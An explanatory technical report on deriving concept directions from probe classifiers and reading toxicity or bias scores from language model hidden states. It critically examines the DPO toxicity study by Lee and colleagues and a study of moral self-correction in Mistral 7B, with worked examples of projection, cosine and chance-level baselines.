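# Measuring a language model's internal stance with concept directions taken from separate classifiers

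## What a concept direction is and how a score is read from it

A large language model converts text into long lists of numbers and computes its reply from them. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how such models work inside, look for human concepts in those numbers. One technique aims to measure a model's internal stance, its orientation for or against a concept such as abusive language or a political party. A researcher trains a simple classifier on an outside collection of labelled texts, for instance toxic and harmless comments, or tweets by politicians of two parties. The classifier's weights define a direction, and the stance score measures how far the model's internal numbers point along that direction while the model works on something else. The researcher claims that this score reveals the model's internal stance, but that claim can be false even when the score is calculated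 correctly.

### Hidden states, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector of *d* numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. The open model that *What are They Thinking?* (Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues, 2026) examines most closely is Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers and a *d* of 4,096.

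Each layer does two things to a token's vector. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token's vector on its own. Both steps add their output to the vector they received; neither replaces it. If x is the vector that enters a layer, and we ignore a rescaling that comes before each step, then

x′ = x + Attention(x, earlier tokens)

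x″ = x′ + FeedForward(x′)

and x″ enters the next layer. von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024), in *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, give the equations in full for the Llama-2 architecture. The name for the running sum is the residual stream, and the usual reference for this way of describing a model is the work of Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

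A hidden state, written h(ℓ), is the vector a model holds for one token after layer ℓ. A text of 100 tokens in a model of 32 layers yields 3,200 hidden states, so a researcher has to choose which to use. Most take either the last token or the average over all tokens. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) gives the reason for preferring the last token of a prompt: attention at that position has access to every earlier token, and the model computes its next token from the final hidden state there.

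### From a probe to a score

A linear probe is a linear classifier that a researcher trains on hidden states to predict a label, leaving the language model itself unchanged. The usual kind is logistic regression. It computes the probability that a text has the label as

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

Here w is a vector of *d* weights, b is a single number called the bias, and w · h is the dot product, found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. Each training text contributes −log p if it has the label and −log(1 − p) if it does not, and fitting the probe means finding the w and b that minimise the total. A confident mistake adds a large amount to this total. Von Rütte and colleagues, like many others, add a penalty on large weights to prevent overfitting.

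The hidden states for which p is exactly one half form a flat surface. The vector w is perpendicular to this surface and points to the side where the label applies, so it can serve as a concept direction. Some researchers find a direction without a classifier, by subtracting the average hidden state of texts without the label from the average of those with it. With logistic regression, the procedure has four steps.

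1. Train. Run every text of the outside dataset through the language model, collect h(ℓ) at a chosen layer, and fit w and b to the labels.
2. Take the weight vector. Discard b and scale w to length one: u = w / ‖w‖.
3. Score each layer. Run the model on the new task and compute the projection s(ℓ) = u · h(ℓ), or the cosine score c(ℓ) = u · h(ℓ) / ‖h(ℓ)‖, which always lies between −1 and 1. The list of scores for one input, one per layer, is its layer profile.
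4. Aggregate. Turn the scores over tokens, layers or prompts into one number, for instance by averaging s(ℓ) over all layers.

Some papers report one minus the cosine score. This value ranges from 0 to 2, and smaller values mean closer agreement with the direction.

Suppose *d* is 2 and training gives w = (3, 4) and b = −15. The length of w is √(9 + 16) = 5, so u = (0.6, 0.8). A hidden state P = (2, 1) has a projection of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. P's length is √5 ≈ 2.24, so its cosine score is about 0.89. Another hidden state, Q = (8, −1), has a projection of 4.8 − 0.8 = 4.0, a length of √65 ≈ 8.06 and a cosine score of about 0.50. Q scores twice as high as P by projection but little more than half as high by cosine. The two formulas disagree because the projection grows with the length of the hidden state and the cosine doesn't depend on it.

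Dropping the bias b means that zero no longer marks the boundary between the classes. The full probe gives P a probability of σ(10 − 15), or about 0.007, and Q a probability of σ(20 − 15), or about 0.993. P has a positive projection and a cosine near 0.9, yet the probe classes it with great confidence as free of the concept. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the average hidden state before fitting. Applying such a direction to states without that subtraction causes a similar shift. Comparisons between projections at one layer are unaffected because the same constant cancels from every difference, but the shift does affect cosine scores and undermines any statement that a model is "on the toxic side" in absolute terms.

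Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, tried 576 configurations of a direction meant to separate correct from faulty programs, in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Among other things, they varied how they built the direction, how they worded the prompt and which tokens they took the hidden state from. No configuration was best throughout. The better way of building the direction stayed the same across benchmarks, but the best prompt wording and token position changed from one benchmark to the other.

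### Transfer to new texts, new tasks and other layers

A stance score depends on transfer, which means using a direction somewhere other than where it was trained. The mildest kind is transfer to new texts. Abdelwahab and colleagues trained probes for concepts such as ambition on contrast pairs, which are pairs of texts written to differ only in the concept. Each text was at most a few sentences long. They then applied the probes to 32-sentence stories in which only the two sentences linking the paragraphs expressed the concept. In the story they print, the ambition probe's output rises above 0.5 as the words come to imply ambition, then falls again. Because a language model wrote both the short texts and the stories, the test changes the length of the text more than its style.

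On new texts, a probe's scores can also keep roughly the right order while their absolute values are wrong. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026, *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*) trained tiny two-layer models on sequences of nested brackets and fitted probes for the depth of nesting. On sequences longer or deeper than those in training, the probes' predictions still correlated with the true depth, but they were less accurate than guessing the average every time. If stance scores behave the same way, researchers can rely more on which of two texts scores higher than on either score alone.

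Using a direction on a new task is harder, for example when the direction comes from classifying finished comments and the researcher applies it to a model that is answering a question. Ribeiro and colleagues found that a direction failed to transfer between tasks on a benchmark of 1,140 programming tasks. They built pairs of programs that differed by a single planted bug, and the resulting direction distinguished the correct program from the faulty one with high accuracy. It did not work for picking the correct program out of four candidates for tasks in the same benchmark. The planted bugs came from small mechanical edits, whereas the candidates could be wrong in many different ways.

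A probe's direction may also lose its meaning at layers where the probe wasn't trained. The toxicity probe in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), for example, was trained only on the last layer. Hidden states have the same number of entries at every layer, so the dot product always returns a number, whether or not the direction still means anything there. The direction may still carry over, because whatever one layer adds to the residual stream stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites a technique called the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to earlier layers and gets recognisable predictions. But the same passage describes a successor, the tuned lens, which adds a separately fitted correction for each layer. These corrections would be unnecessary if all layers used the same coordinates.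 Abdelwahab and colleagues, Ribeiro and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by fitting a new direction at every layer.

An experiment on internal stance may need all three kinds of transfer to work at once, and if any fail, researchers can't tell which from the final score.

### Three readings of a high score

Even if the transfer works, a high score could mean three different things. The text in front of the model may contain the concept (the content reading). The model may represent the author of the text, or someone speaking in it, as holding the attitude (the speaker reading). Or the model itself may be inclined to answer or act in line with that attitude (the disposition reading). Only the disposition reading amounts to an internal stance in the ordinary sense.

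Suppose a user pastes in the comment "You are a worthless idiot" and asks whether a forum should remove it, and the model replies that it should because the comment is abusive. A good toxicity direction will give high scores on the comment's tokens, and the content reading is correct. The speaker reading may also be correct if the model represents the commenter as hostile, though the user is a different person and may well be the target. The disposition reading is wrong, since the model condemned the insult. The model probably had to represent the comment as abusive in order to condemn it, so a high score is expected even from a model with the opposite disposition. Using the hidden state just before the reply begins does not remove the ambiguity, because attention can carry information about the comment to that position too.

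To tell whether a score reflects the content of a text or the attitude of its speaker, a researcher needs texts where the two differ, such as a bigot writing politely or a victim quoting abuse. To establish that the score reflects a disposition of the model, the researcher has to show that it predicts the model's behavior when the content of the input stays the same.

von Rütte and colleagues supply a case where detection and conduct diverge. They trained probes for appropriateness, which in their definition means complying with harmless requests and refusing toxic ones. In two chat models of 7 billion parameters the probes did almost equally well, with an accuracy of about 90% in the late layers of Llama-2-chat and 85% in Mistral-instruct. Yet Mistral-instruct complied with 89.1% of the test prompts and Llama-2-chat with 48.4%. Accuracy is a property of the probe over many texts and differs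 from the score of any one text, but the comparison shows how little the presence of a clear direction tells us about behaviour. The ambition scores of Abdelwahab and colleagues, for their part, support the content reading and perhaps the speaker reading. The ambition in the stories belongs to the characters.

Descriptions of results often don't specify which of the three readings is meant. *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality* (2024), for example, uses the phrase "morality levels in hidden states", which could mean any of them. Whether the later cases succeed depends on which reading they establish.

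### Decodable information and used information

Finding information in a hidden state does not show that the model uses it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes this limitation to the design of the method. The model and the probe train separately, on different tasks, and the probe's accuracy has no connection with the model's output.

A probe's accuracy may even come from memorisation. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, test for this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label and training the same kind of probe on those labels. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents this measure as the baseline for probes. On hidden states from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy for parts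 of speech and 71.2% for random labels, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. These results favour linear probes, but Belinkov points out that control tasks suit properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to build them for properties of whole sentences. Toxicity and party allegiance are mostly properties of whole sentences.

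Passing such a control shows that the information is in the hidden state, but it may be there for reasons unrelated to the task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help. A probe recovered tense from one such encoder with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for an encoder trained on ordinary data. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the encoders started with.

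The direct test of whether a model uses the information a probe finds is to remove that information and measure how the model's predictions change. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) did this with BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words. A linear probe could tell where phrases begin with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the more common answer. Removing every direction that allowed this barely changed BERT's word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Removing part-of-speech information in the same way cut accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%, while removing an equal number of random directions cut it to 56.5%. So BERT uses some of the information a probe can find, but probe accuracy did not show which.

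A single direction can mix components that the model uses to produce its answers with components that it doesn't use. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a truth probe for the open model Gemma-2-9B and broke it into components with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits hidden states into many candidate features. Removing features that aligned with the probe and also strongly affected the model's output flipped 13 to 27% of its true-or-false answers. Removing the same number of features that only aligned with the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. When the researchers chose the features on one half of the data and tested on the other, the first two figures were 12.2% and 8.5%, so the difference is real but smaller than it first appeared. Removing the features that only aligned with the probe changed the probe's score more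 than removing those that also affected the output. A stance score can therefore change substantially while the model's answers change little.

Removing a direction in this way is a form of steering, in which a researcher adds a direction to the hidden states during generation, or removes it, to see whether the output changes. Adding it replaces h with h + αu, where α sets the strength. Removing it replaces h with h − (u · h)u, whose projection on u is zero. If the output changes as predicted, it depends on the direction, but this alone does not show what stance the model had without the intervention. Von Rütte and colleagues found that the probes that detected a concept most accurately were not always the best for steering, and that their attempts to steer for appropriateness conflated it with plain compliance.

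## A toxicity direction trained on labelled online comments

The toxicity direction that later studies use for measurement comes from *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, which Andrew Lee and five colleagues published in January 2024. They wanted to know how training on preferences makes a model less abusive, and they needed a toxicity direction to find the weights involved, not to measure the model's stance. They used GPT2-medium, a 2019 model with 24 layers, hidden states of 1,024 numbers and about 355 million parameters. The conference version added Llama2-7b. Both models are small and old by current standards.

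### The comments and the probe

The training texts came from the Jigsaw toxic comment dataset, which is drawn from the talk pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. According to the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, a comment counts as toxic if most of its annotators called it toxic. Five narrower labels cover severe toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults and attacks on someone's identity. *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Model Bias* (2019) quotes Jigsaw's definition from a related dataset, in which a toxic comment is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and somewhat likely to make people leave the discussion. This definition covers a comment's tone and its effect on readers, not the writer's beliefs.

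Lee and colleagues report using 561,808 comments, 90% for training and 10% for validation. They ran each comment through GPT2-medium, averaged the last layer's hidden states over all tokens, and trained a linear probe on the averages. The probe classified 94% of the validation comments correctly.

Most of the comments are harmless, which makes that figure less impressive. *DAPI* (2025), which also trains toxicity probes on Jigsaw data, counts 15,294 toxic comments among 159,571, so a classifier that always answers "non-toxic" would be right 90.4% of the time. If Lee and colleagues' validation set had the same balance, their probe removed a little over a third of that classifier's errors. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* doesn't report the balance, and its total number of comments is hard to match. TensorFlow's copy of the English data, for example, has 223,549 labelled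 comments. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) avoids the problem by testing on equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, so guessing scores 50%.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, repeated the procedure on four models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). The probes' accuracy ranged from 91.0% for Mistral-7B to 96.1% for Gemma-2-2B. If nine in ten comments are harmless, labelling every comment harmless would be 90% accurate, only one percentage point below the Mistral probe.

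### Reading the direction and subtracting it

A language model chooses its next token by taking the dot product of the final hidden state with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. A larger product makes a token more probable. Lee and colleagues replaced the hidden state with the toxicity direction and found that almost all the tokens with the largest products were obscenities.

The same check gives more mixed results in other models. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) examined the 50 tokens closest to a Jigsaw-trained direction in each of two models with about 1 billion parameters. About 6 of the 50 were toxic in the model trained on ordinary web text, and about 11 in the model whose training data also included posts from the forum 4chan.

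Lee and colleagues then tested whether the direction affects what GPT2-medium writes. They gave the model 1,199 prompts known to elicit extremely toxic continuations and subtracted a fixed multiple of the direction from the last layer's hidden states as it generated text. They scored the results with Perspective API, an automated toxicity detector. Average toxicity fell from 0.453 to 0.245, compared with 0.208 for a copy of the model that had gone through preference training. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 21.7 to 23.56 with the subtraction and to 23.34 with preference training. The researchers chose the size of the subtraction to keep its perplexity close to that of the preference-trained model.

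So the direction influences the output, but the test has two limits. First, the published comparison includes no random direction of the same length, which would show how much of the drop any change of that size produces. Second, the test subtracts the direction at the last layer, just before the model scores the vocabulary. Apart from a final rescaling, this lowers each token's score in proportion to the dot product of that token's vector with the direction. Obscenities have the largest dot products, so their scores fall the most. We would therefore expect less swearing even if nothing earlier in the model used the direction.

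When Yang and colleagues repeated the subtraction, toxicity fell in all four models, though the loss of fluency varied. In Llama-3.1-8B, toxicity, measured with a different detector, fell from 0.496 to 0.335, and perplexity rose from about 7 to about 15.

### What preference training left in place

The preference training was direct preference optimization (DPO). Each training example has a prompt, a preferred continuation y₊ and a rejected continuation y₋. DPO adjusts the model π to minimise

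−log σ( β log [π(y₊) / π₀(y₊)] − β log [π(y₋) / π₀(y₋)] ),

where π₀ is a frozen copy of the original model and β, here 0.1, sets how strongly the comparison counts. The loss falls as the preferred continuation gains probability relative to the rejected one, with the frozen copy as the baseline for both.

Lee and colleagues built 24,576 such pairs from Wikipedia sentences. GPT2-medium generated the preferred continuations normally. For the rejected ones, a technique called PPLM pushed the model's hidden states toward what the toxicity probe classed as toxic. The training acted on features related to the direction, which is unsurprising because the same probe defined the direction and shaped the text that the model learned to avoid. The fall in toxicity is better evidence because it was measured on separate prompts with a separate detector.

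To see what had changed inside, the researchers split each feed-forward network into its parts:

FeedForward(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + m₄₀₉₆v₄₀₉₆

Each value vector vᵢ is a fixed set of weights that the network adds to the residual stream, scaled by an activation mᵢ that depends on the input. The researchers picked the 128 value vectors with the highest cosine similarity to the toxicity direction. Many of those they inspected raise the probability of obscenities or insults.

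DPO hardly changed these vectors. Every set of weights in the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its version before DPO. But on prompts that elicit toxic text, the most toxic value vectors activated less strongly, because many small weight changes in earlier layers had together shifted the hidden states. Llama2-7b's feed-forward networks contain gates that can block a value vector, and after DPO these gates switched the toxic vectors off.

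Yang and colleagues later showed that this explains only part of the effect. In the original models, they replaced the activations of the 256 value vectors closest to the toxicity direction with their post-DPO activations and changed nothing else. This reproduced 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT2-medium, 16.5% in Mistral-7B, and about 3% or less in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The rest came from small shifts spread over the whole network. Between 52% and 58% of value vectors contributed less along the toxicity direction after DPO, and the others contributed more. Some of the reduction came from vectors that point away from toxicity and became more active. When they made the same replacement for all the vectors whose contribution had fallen, the reduction came close to DPO's or exceeded it. In GPT2-medium, toxicity fell to 0.139, compared with 0.210 after DPO.

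These results show that a model's stance cannot be inferred only from the toxic vectors stored in its weights. GPT2-medium has the same toxic vectors before and after DPO, but it produces far less toxic text afterwards. The vectors make the model able to write toxic text, but its disposition to do so depends on how strongly particular inputs activate them.

A stance score is computed from hidden states, so it could in principle detect the change. Yang and colleagues' measurements suggest that it would, since the combined contribution along the toxicity direction fell after DPO. However, they averaged activations over tokens the models generated. A model that writes fewer swear words also has fewer in its context, so some of the fall may reflect the different text rather than a changed inclination. Running the models from before and after DPO on identical text would separate these two effects.

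### A random remnant in the direction

The probe formula in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* applies a softmax to the product of one weight vector and the hidden state. A softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to one. With a single score it always returns 1, so the formula must be shorthand. It may stand for the logistic form, which Yang and colleagues write out, or for a classifier with two rows of weights, one per class, in which the toxic row serves as the direction. The two-row version has a flaw that matters for cosine scores. The derivation below is original to this report.

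Call the toxic row t and the non-toxic row n, and leave out the biases. The probability that a hidden state h is toxic is

p = e^(t·h) / (e^(t·h) + e^(n·h)) = σ((t − n) · h).

Only the difference t − n matters. Adding any vector c to both rows multiplies every term in the fraction by e^(c·h), which cancels.

Adding the same vector to both rows does change the cosine with t alone. Suppose h = (2, 1), t = (3, 4) and n = (0, 0). The difference t − n is (3, 4), p is σ(10), and the cosine of h with t is 0.89. Adding c = (−6, 0) to both rows gives t = (−3, 4) and n = (−6, 0). The difference and p are unchanged, but the cosine of h with t is now −0.18. The two classifiers give the same p for every input, but the cosine of this hidden state with the toxic row is positive for one and negative for the other.

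Ordinary training does not remove this ambiguity. Let y be 1 for a toxic comment and 0 for a harmless one. The gradient of the loss −log p (or −log(1 − p) for a harmless comment) is

(p − y)h for row t, and −(p − y)h for row n.

The two gradients are exact opposites, so each training step moves the rows by equal amounts in opposite directions, and their sum never changes. If s is the sum of the two rows' starting values, then at the end of training

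t = ½(t − n) + ½s.

The first half determines the predictions, and the second is left over from the starting values, which are usually random. Adam, a popular training method that rescales each step, also preserves the sum, because it rescales opposite gradients identically. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, gradually shrinks the second half toward zero. *Neural Mechanics* (2020) proves more generally that whenever adding the same constant to a group of weights leaves the loss unchanged, idealised continuous training conserves their sum, but adding weight decay makes the sum decay exponentially.

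How much the remnant matters depends on its length. In 1,024 dimensions a random vector is almost perpendicular to any given direction, so the cosine between t and the useful direction t − n is about

‖t − n‖ / √(‖t − n‖² + ‖s‖²).

If t − n and s are equally long, this is 0.71, and if t − n is five times as long as s, it is 0.98. With the default starting values in PyTorch, a common software library, s has a length of about 0.8. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* lists training settings for DPO and PPLM but no weight decay, optimiser or starting values for the probe, so the size of any remnant of s is unknown. The obscenities at the top of the vocabulary list show that any remnant didn't obscure what the probe had learned.

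A weaker remnant could still distort a layer profile. If the hidden states at one layer share a large common component, the remnant shifts all their scores by a similar amount, and this shift can differ from layer to layer. As with the dropped bias, comparisons within a layer would mostly still hold, but the profile's shape, or the sign of a score near zero, could depend partly on the starting values. Using t − n instead of t removes the problem, as does using a difference of class means, which has no starting values.

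### Vocabulary, hostility or disapproval

Even without a random remnant, the direction can only reflect what separates toxic from harmless comments in the data, and the most obvious candidate is vocabulary. In the Jigsaw data that *DAPI* describes, 8,449 comments carry the obscenity label and 7,877 the insult label, while only 478 are threats. According to the dataset's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, comments containing profanity are likely to count as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent, even if they are jokes or self-deprecating. The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) calls this lexical bias, meaning that the presence of certain words drives the label.

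An experiment by Yang and colleagues supports the vocabulary interpretation. They used the probe's toxicity direction to decide which activations to raise or lower, then replaced it with a direction that needed no labelled comments. They built the replacement by averaging the stored vectors of five swear words and subtracting the average for "hello", "thanks", "friend", "peace" and "welcome". At one setting, the probe's direction cut toxicity in Llama-3.1-8B from 0.496 to 0.183, and the ten-word direction cut it to 0.258. The probe's direction did better in all four models, so it captures something beyond these ten words, but they account for much of its effect.

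An example from Lee and colleagues shows the same thing. GPT2-medium continued the prompt "Holy" with a swear word and a happy remark about having bought a book. After the researchers subtracted a value vector close to the toxicity direction, the continuation became "Cow!" and a remark about having waited for this for a while. The original continuation was vulgar but not hostile, and the subtraction removed the vulgarity.

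It is harder to show that the probe learned hostility. It may well have learned something about it, since insults are hostile as well as rude, but showing this would require testing the probe on text that has only one of the two qualities, such as polite threats and friendly swearing. The labels are also a problem. *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation* (2023) found toxic comments labelled non-toxic in the Jigsaw training set. Annotators' attitudes can also shape what counts as toxic. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) found that annotators who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate African American English as toxic. The study did not examine the Jigsaw annotators, but a probe trained on labels with this pattern would learn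 it too.

The direction may also pick up disapproval, including disapproval of abuse. Lee and colleagues selected value vectors for their similarity to the direction, and one of these vectors promotes "disgrace", "shameful", "coward" and "unacceptable". These words occur in insults, but a moderator might also use them to condemn an insult. A model that calls a comment shameful could therefore score higher on toxicity than one that ignores the comment. This is a serious problem for anyone who applies the direction to prompts that ask a model to correct its own harmful answers, because these prompts mention harm to reject it.

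Even a direction that captured hostility perfectly would not show whether the model favours hostility. *Aligned Probing* (Waldis, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 models from the OLMo, Llama and Mistral families and found that those that encode the toxicity of their input more strongly generate less toxic text. The paper reports causal as well as correlational evidence, and the finding fits the earlier example of a model that represents a comment as abusive in order to condemn it.

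Training the probe on the model's own writing would make the direction a closer measure of the model's disposition. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) takes a model's responses to toxic prompts, averages the hidden states over each response alone, and labels each response with a separate toxicity classifier. The probe learns to distinguish the model's toxic replies from its harmless ones, though it still depends on the classifier's definition of toxicity.

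## Layer-by-layer toxicity scores during moral self-correction

Within a year of the toxicity probe's publication, another group used the same kind of direction for measurement. *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality*, which Guangliang Liu and three colleagues presented at the EMNLP conference in November 2024, examines what happens inside a model when a user tells it to avoid toxic or biased answers. Such instructions often improve the answers, an effect the researchers call moral self-correction. It is "intrinsic" when the model gets only a general instruction and no feedback about what was wrong. The researchers compared hidden states with and without the instruction and found small differences. They proposed that self-correction is superficial, meaning that the model takes a shortcut to a better answer while the immorality in its hidden states remains. This inference depends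 on what counts as a small difference.

### Three tasks and two ways of building a direction

All the experiments use a version of Mistral 7B without safety training, because safety training affects self-correction. On the RealToxicity benchmark, the model completes the beginnings of sentences over ten rounds. The first prompt asks for non-toxic content, and each later prompt asks the model to evaluate the toxicity of its last completion and write a less toxic one. BBQ is a multiple-choice test of stereotypes. One question asks which of two friends, one gay and one pansexual, probably takes good care of children. The text gives no evidence either way, so the correct answer is that one can't tell. In Winogender, the model fills in the missing pronoun in a sentence about, for example, a secretary and a visitor, and "they" counts as correct. BBQ and Winogender run for five rounds, and the first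 prompt includes an instruction to avoid stereotypes.

Self-correction beat the baseline (the same question without the instruction) on all three benchmarks. On the two multiple-choice tasks, all the improvement came in the first round, while the RealToxicity completions kept improving over several rounds.

*Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality* measures toxicity in the hidden states with a one-layer classifier trained on the Jigsaw comments, using the weights for the non-toxic class as the direction. The paper reports 91% accuracy but not the balance of classes, so this classifier too may do little better than one that labels every comment harmless. The weights of a single class also contain the random remnant described earlier. If that remnant had the same length as the useful part of the direction, it would add a random error of about 0.011 to each cosine score, which is large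 compared with the scores below.

The researchers describe these scores as cosine similarities that range from 0 to 2, where lower is better. Both details fit one minus the cosine similarity, which is 0 when a hidden state points exactly along the non-toxic direction.

The researchers used no classifier for bias because they considered stereotypes often implicit. They rewrote benchmark items as biased statements, sampled ten for each experiment, and used the hidden states of these statements at each layer as the direction. One Winogender statement is "The nurse notified the patient that her shift would be ending in an hour." They did not subtract the hidden states of unbiased statements, so the direction contains everything the ten statements have in common, including topic and grammar. The nurse sentence is also not biased in itself, since many nurses are women. Subtracting the hidden state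 of the same sentence with "their" in place of "her" would have isolated the pronoun.

### What the layer profiles show

Toxicity scores with and without self-correction overlap in the early layers. They diverge at about layer 15 on BBQ and Winogender and at about layer 23 on RealToxicity, which the researchers call the transition layers. After layer 23, toxicity scores improve with more rounds of self-correction. On the multiple-choice tasks, the scores from different rounds converge by the last layer, which is consistent with accuracy not improving after the first round.

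From layer 23 on, the best toxicity score is about 0.98 and the worst about 1.03. The researchers conclude that the instruction cannot bring immorality close to zero and only slightly improves the hidden states.

They also compared three instructions on Winogender. Accuracy was 0.633 with a general request to avoid stereotypes, 0.642 with a request that mentioned gender, and 1.00 with an instruction to answer "they". More specific instructions moved the hidden states away from the biased statements. The researchers treat a similarity of −1 as the absence of immorality for bias, but use zero for toxicity. Even the last instruction did not bring the similarity to −1, so by this standard the model's hidden states were still immoral when it answered every question correctly.

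The researchers scored the outputs of the attention steps and the feed-forward networks separately. Attention outputs became steadily less immoral over the rounds on all three benchmarks. Feed-forward outputs became more immoral on BBQ and Winogender, passing the baseline by the second round, but stayed slightly below it on RealToxicity. The researchers interpret this as the shortcut, in which self-correction changes how the model associates tokens through attention but doesn't reduce the immoral knowledge stored in the feed-forward networks.

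This reading has two problems. First, an instruction in a prompt never changes the model's weights, so what they store stays the same even when the correction is deep. The DPO results also showed that toxicity can fall sharply while the toxic value vectors stay almost intact. Second, cosine scores don't measure how much each component adds to the hidden state. Suppose an attention output has length 1 and a cosine of 0.10 with the direction, and a feed-forward output has length 10 and a cosine of 0.05. The attention output has the higher score, but it adds only 0.1 along the direction, while the feed-forward output adds 0.5. A comparison of components should use projections, which, unlike cosines, add up across components.

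### Predicting which instruction works

The study's most useful result is that a classifier could predict from layer profiles whether changing the prompt from p₁ to p₂ would correct a wrong answer. The researchers had GPT-4 write 50 paraphrases of the instruction to avoid stereotypes, and they trained the classifier on questions that the model answered wrongly under p₁. The classifier's input was the profile under p₂ minus the profile under p₁, for the first 28 layers. Its accuracy ranged from 88.2% for stereotypes about physical appearance to 98.0% for religion, and was 91.7% on Winogender.

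These figures need to be compared with how often p₂ succeeds, which the paper doesn't report. *Is Moral Self-correction An Innate Capability of Large Language Models?* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested the same instructions on Mistral 7B, which allows a rough estimate. Accuracy on physical appearance rose from 86.8% to 98.2%, so self-correction must have corrected at least 11.4 of the 13.2 percentage points of wrong answers, or 86%. For religion, the same calculation gives at least 59%. If p₁ is the prompt without an instruction and the two studies' results are comparable, a classifier that always predicts success would be right about 86% of the time on physical appearance, close to the reported 88.2%. On religion, it might be right only about 59% of the time, well below the reported 98.0%.

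Another possible weakness is overlap between training and test data. The 50 paraphrases are nearly identical, so a question will give similar profiles, and usually the same outcome, under any two of them. If the researchers split the data at random, the classifier could have learned which questions are easy to repair. Keeping every version of a question on the same side of the split would prevent this, but the paper doesn't state how they split the data.

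If the prediction holds up, it counts against the superficial hypothesis, because here the kind of difference between profiles that the researchers dismiss as slight predicts whether the model's answer will change.

### What a score of 0.98 means

A score near 1 does not mean the hidden state is half immoral, even though 1 is the midpoint of the 0-to-2 scale. The following calculation, which is original to this report, shows this.

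If the scores are one minus the cosine, scores of 0.98 and 1.03 correspond to cosines of +0.02 and −0.03 with the non-toxic direction. The angles are 88.9 and 91.7 degrees, so both sets of hidden states are almost perpendicular to that direction.

Cosines of this size are also what chance produces. Let u be a vector of length one that points in a random direction in *d* dimensions. Its squared entries add up to 1, and no entry tends to be larger than another, so each squared entry averages 1/*d*. If we rotate the axes so that the first one lies along a given hidden state h, the cosine between u and h is simply the first entry of u. It therefore averages zero, and its standard deviation, or typical distance from zero, is

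1 / √*d*.

Mistral 7B's hidden states have 4,096 entries, so their cosines with random directions have a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016. The two published values, 0.02 and 0.03 in size, are 1.3 and 1.9 standard deviations from zero. About one random direction in five would give a cosine at least as far from zero as the first value, and about one in eighteen at least as far as the second. Qi and colleagues used the same kind of toxicity direction on the same model and plotted average cosines that were all within 0.006 of zero.

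Zero is not a natural target for the toxicity score, because a hidden state would have to lie exactly along the non-toxic direction to reach it. If every text scored zero, the hidden states would differ only in length, and the model could not represent the topic, the grammar or the next word. A cosine of 0.02 means that the direction accounts for 0.04% of the hidden state's squared length, compared with an average of 0.024% for a random direction.

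A better target would come from texts whose toxicity is known. At a given layer, a change from 1.03 to 0.98 would cover the whole distance between plainly abusive and friendly comments if they scored 1.03 and 0.98, but only one sixteenth of it if they scored 1.4 and 0.6. The paper doesn't give these reference scores, so readers can't tell whether the change is slight.

### Why a small difference can still be reliable

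An average difference of 0.05 may be very reliable even though each score is close to chance level. Suppose self-correction lowers the toxicity score by an average of 0.05 over 300 prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between prompts. The standard error of the average is 0.05 / √300, or about 0.003, so the average is about 17 standard errors from zero. The 0.016 figure measures how much scores vary between random directions, not how precisely the researchers can estimate a difference along one fixed direction.

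But a reliable difference may have nothing to do with toxicity. Self-correction prompts contain extra words, which shift the hidden states for every question, and that shift has some component along almost any direction. Let a and b be the averages of the length-one hidden states with and without self-correction. The difference in average cosine along a direction u is u · (a − b), and for random directions its standard deviation is ‖a − b‖ / 64. If a − b has a length of 0.5, the standard deviation is about 0.008, so a difference of 0.05 is more than six standard deviations.

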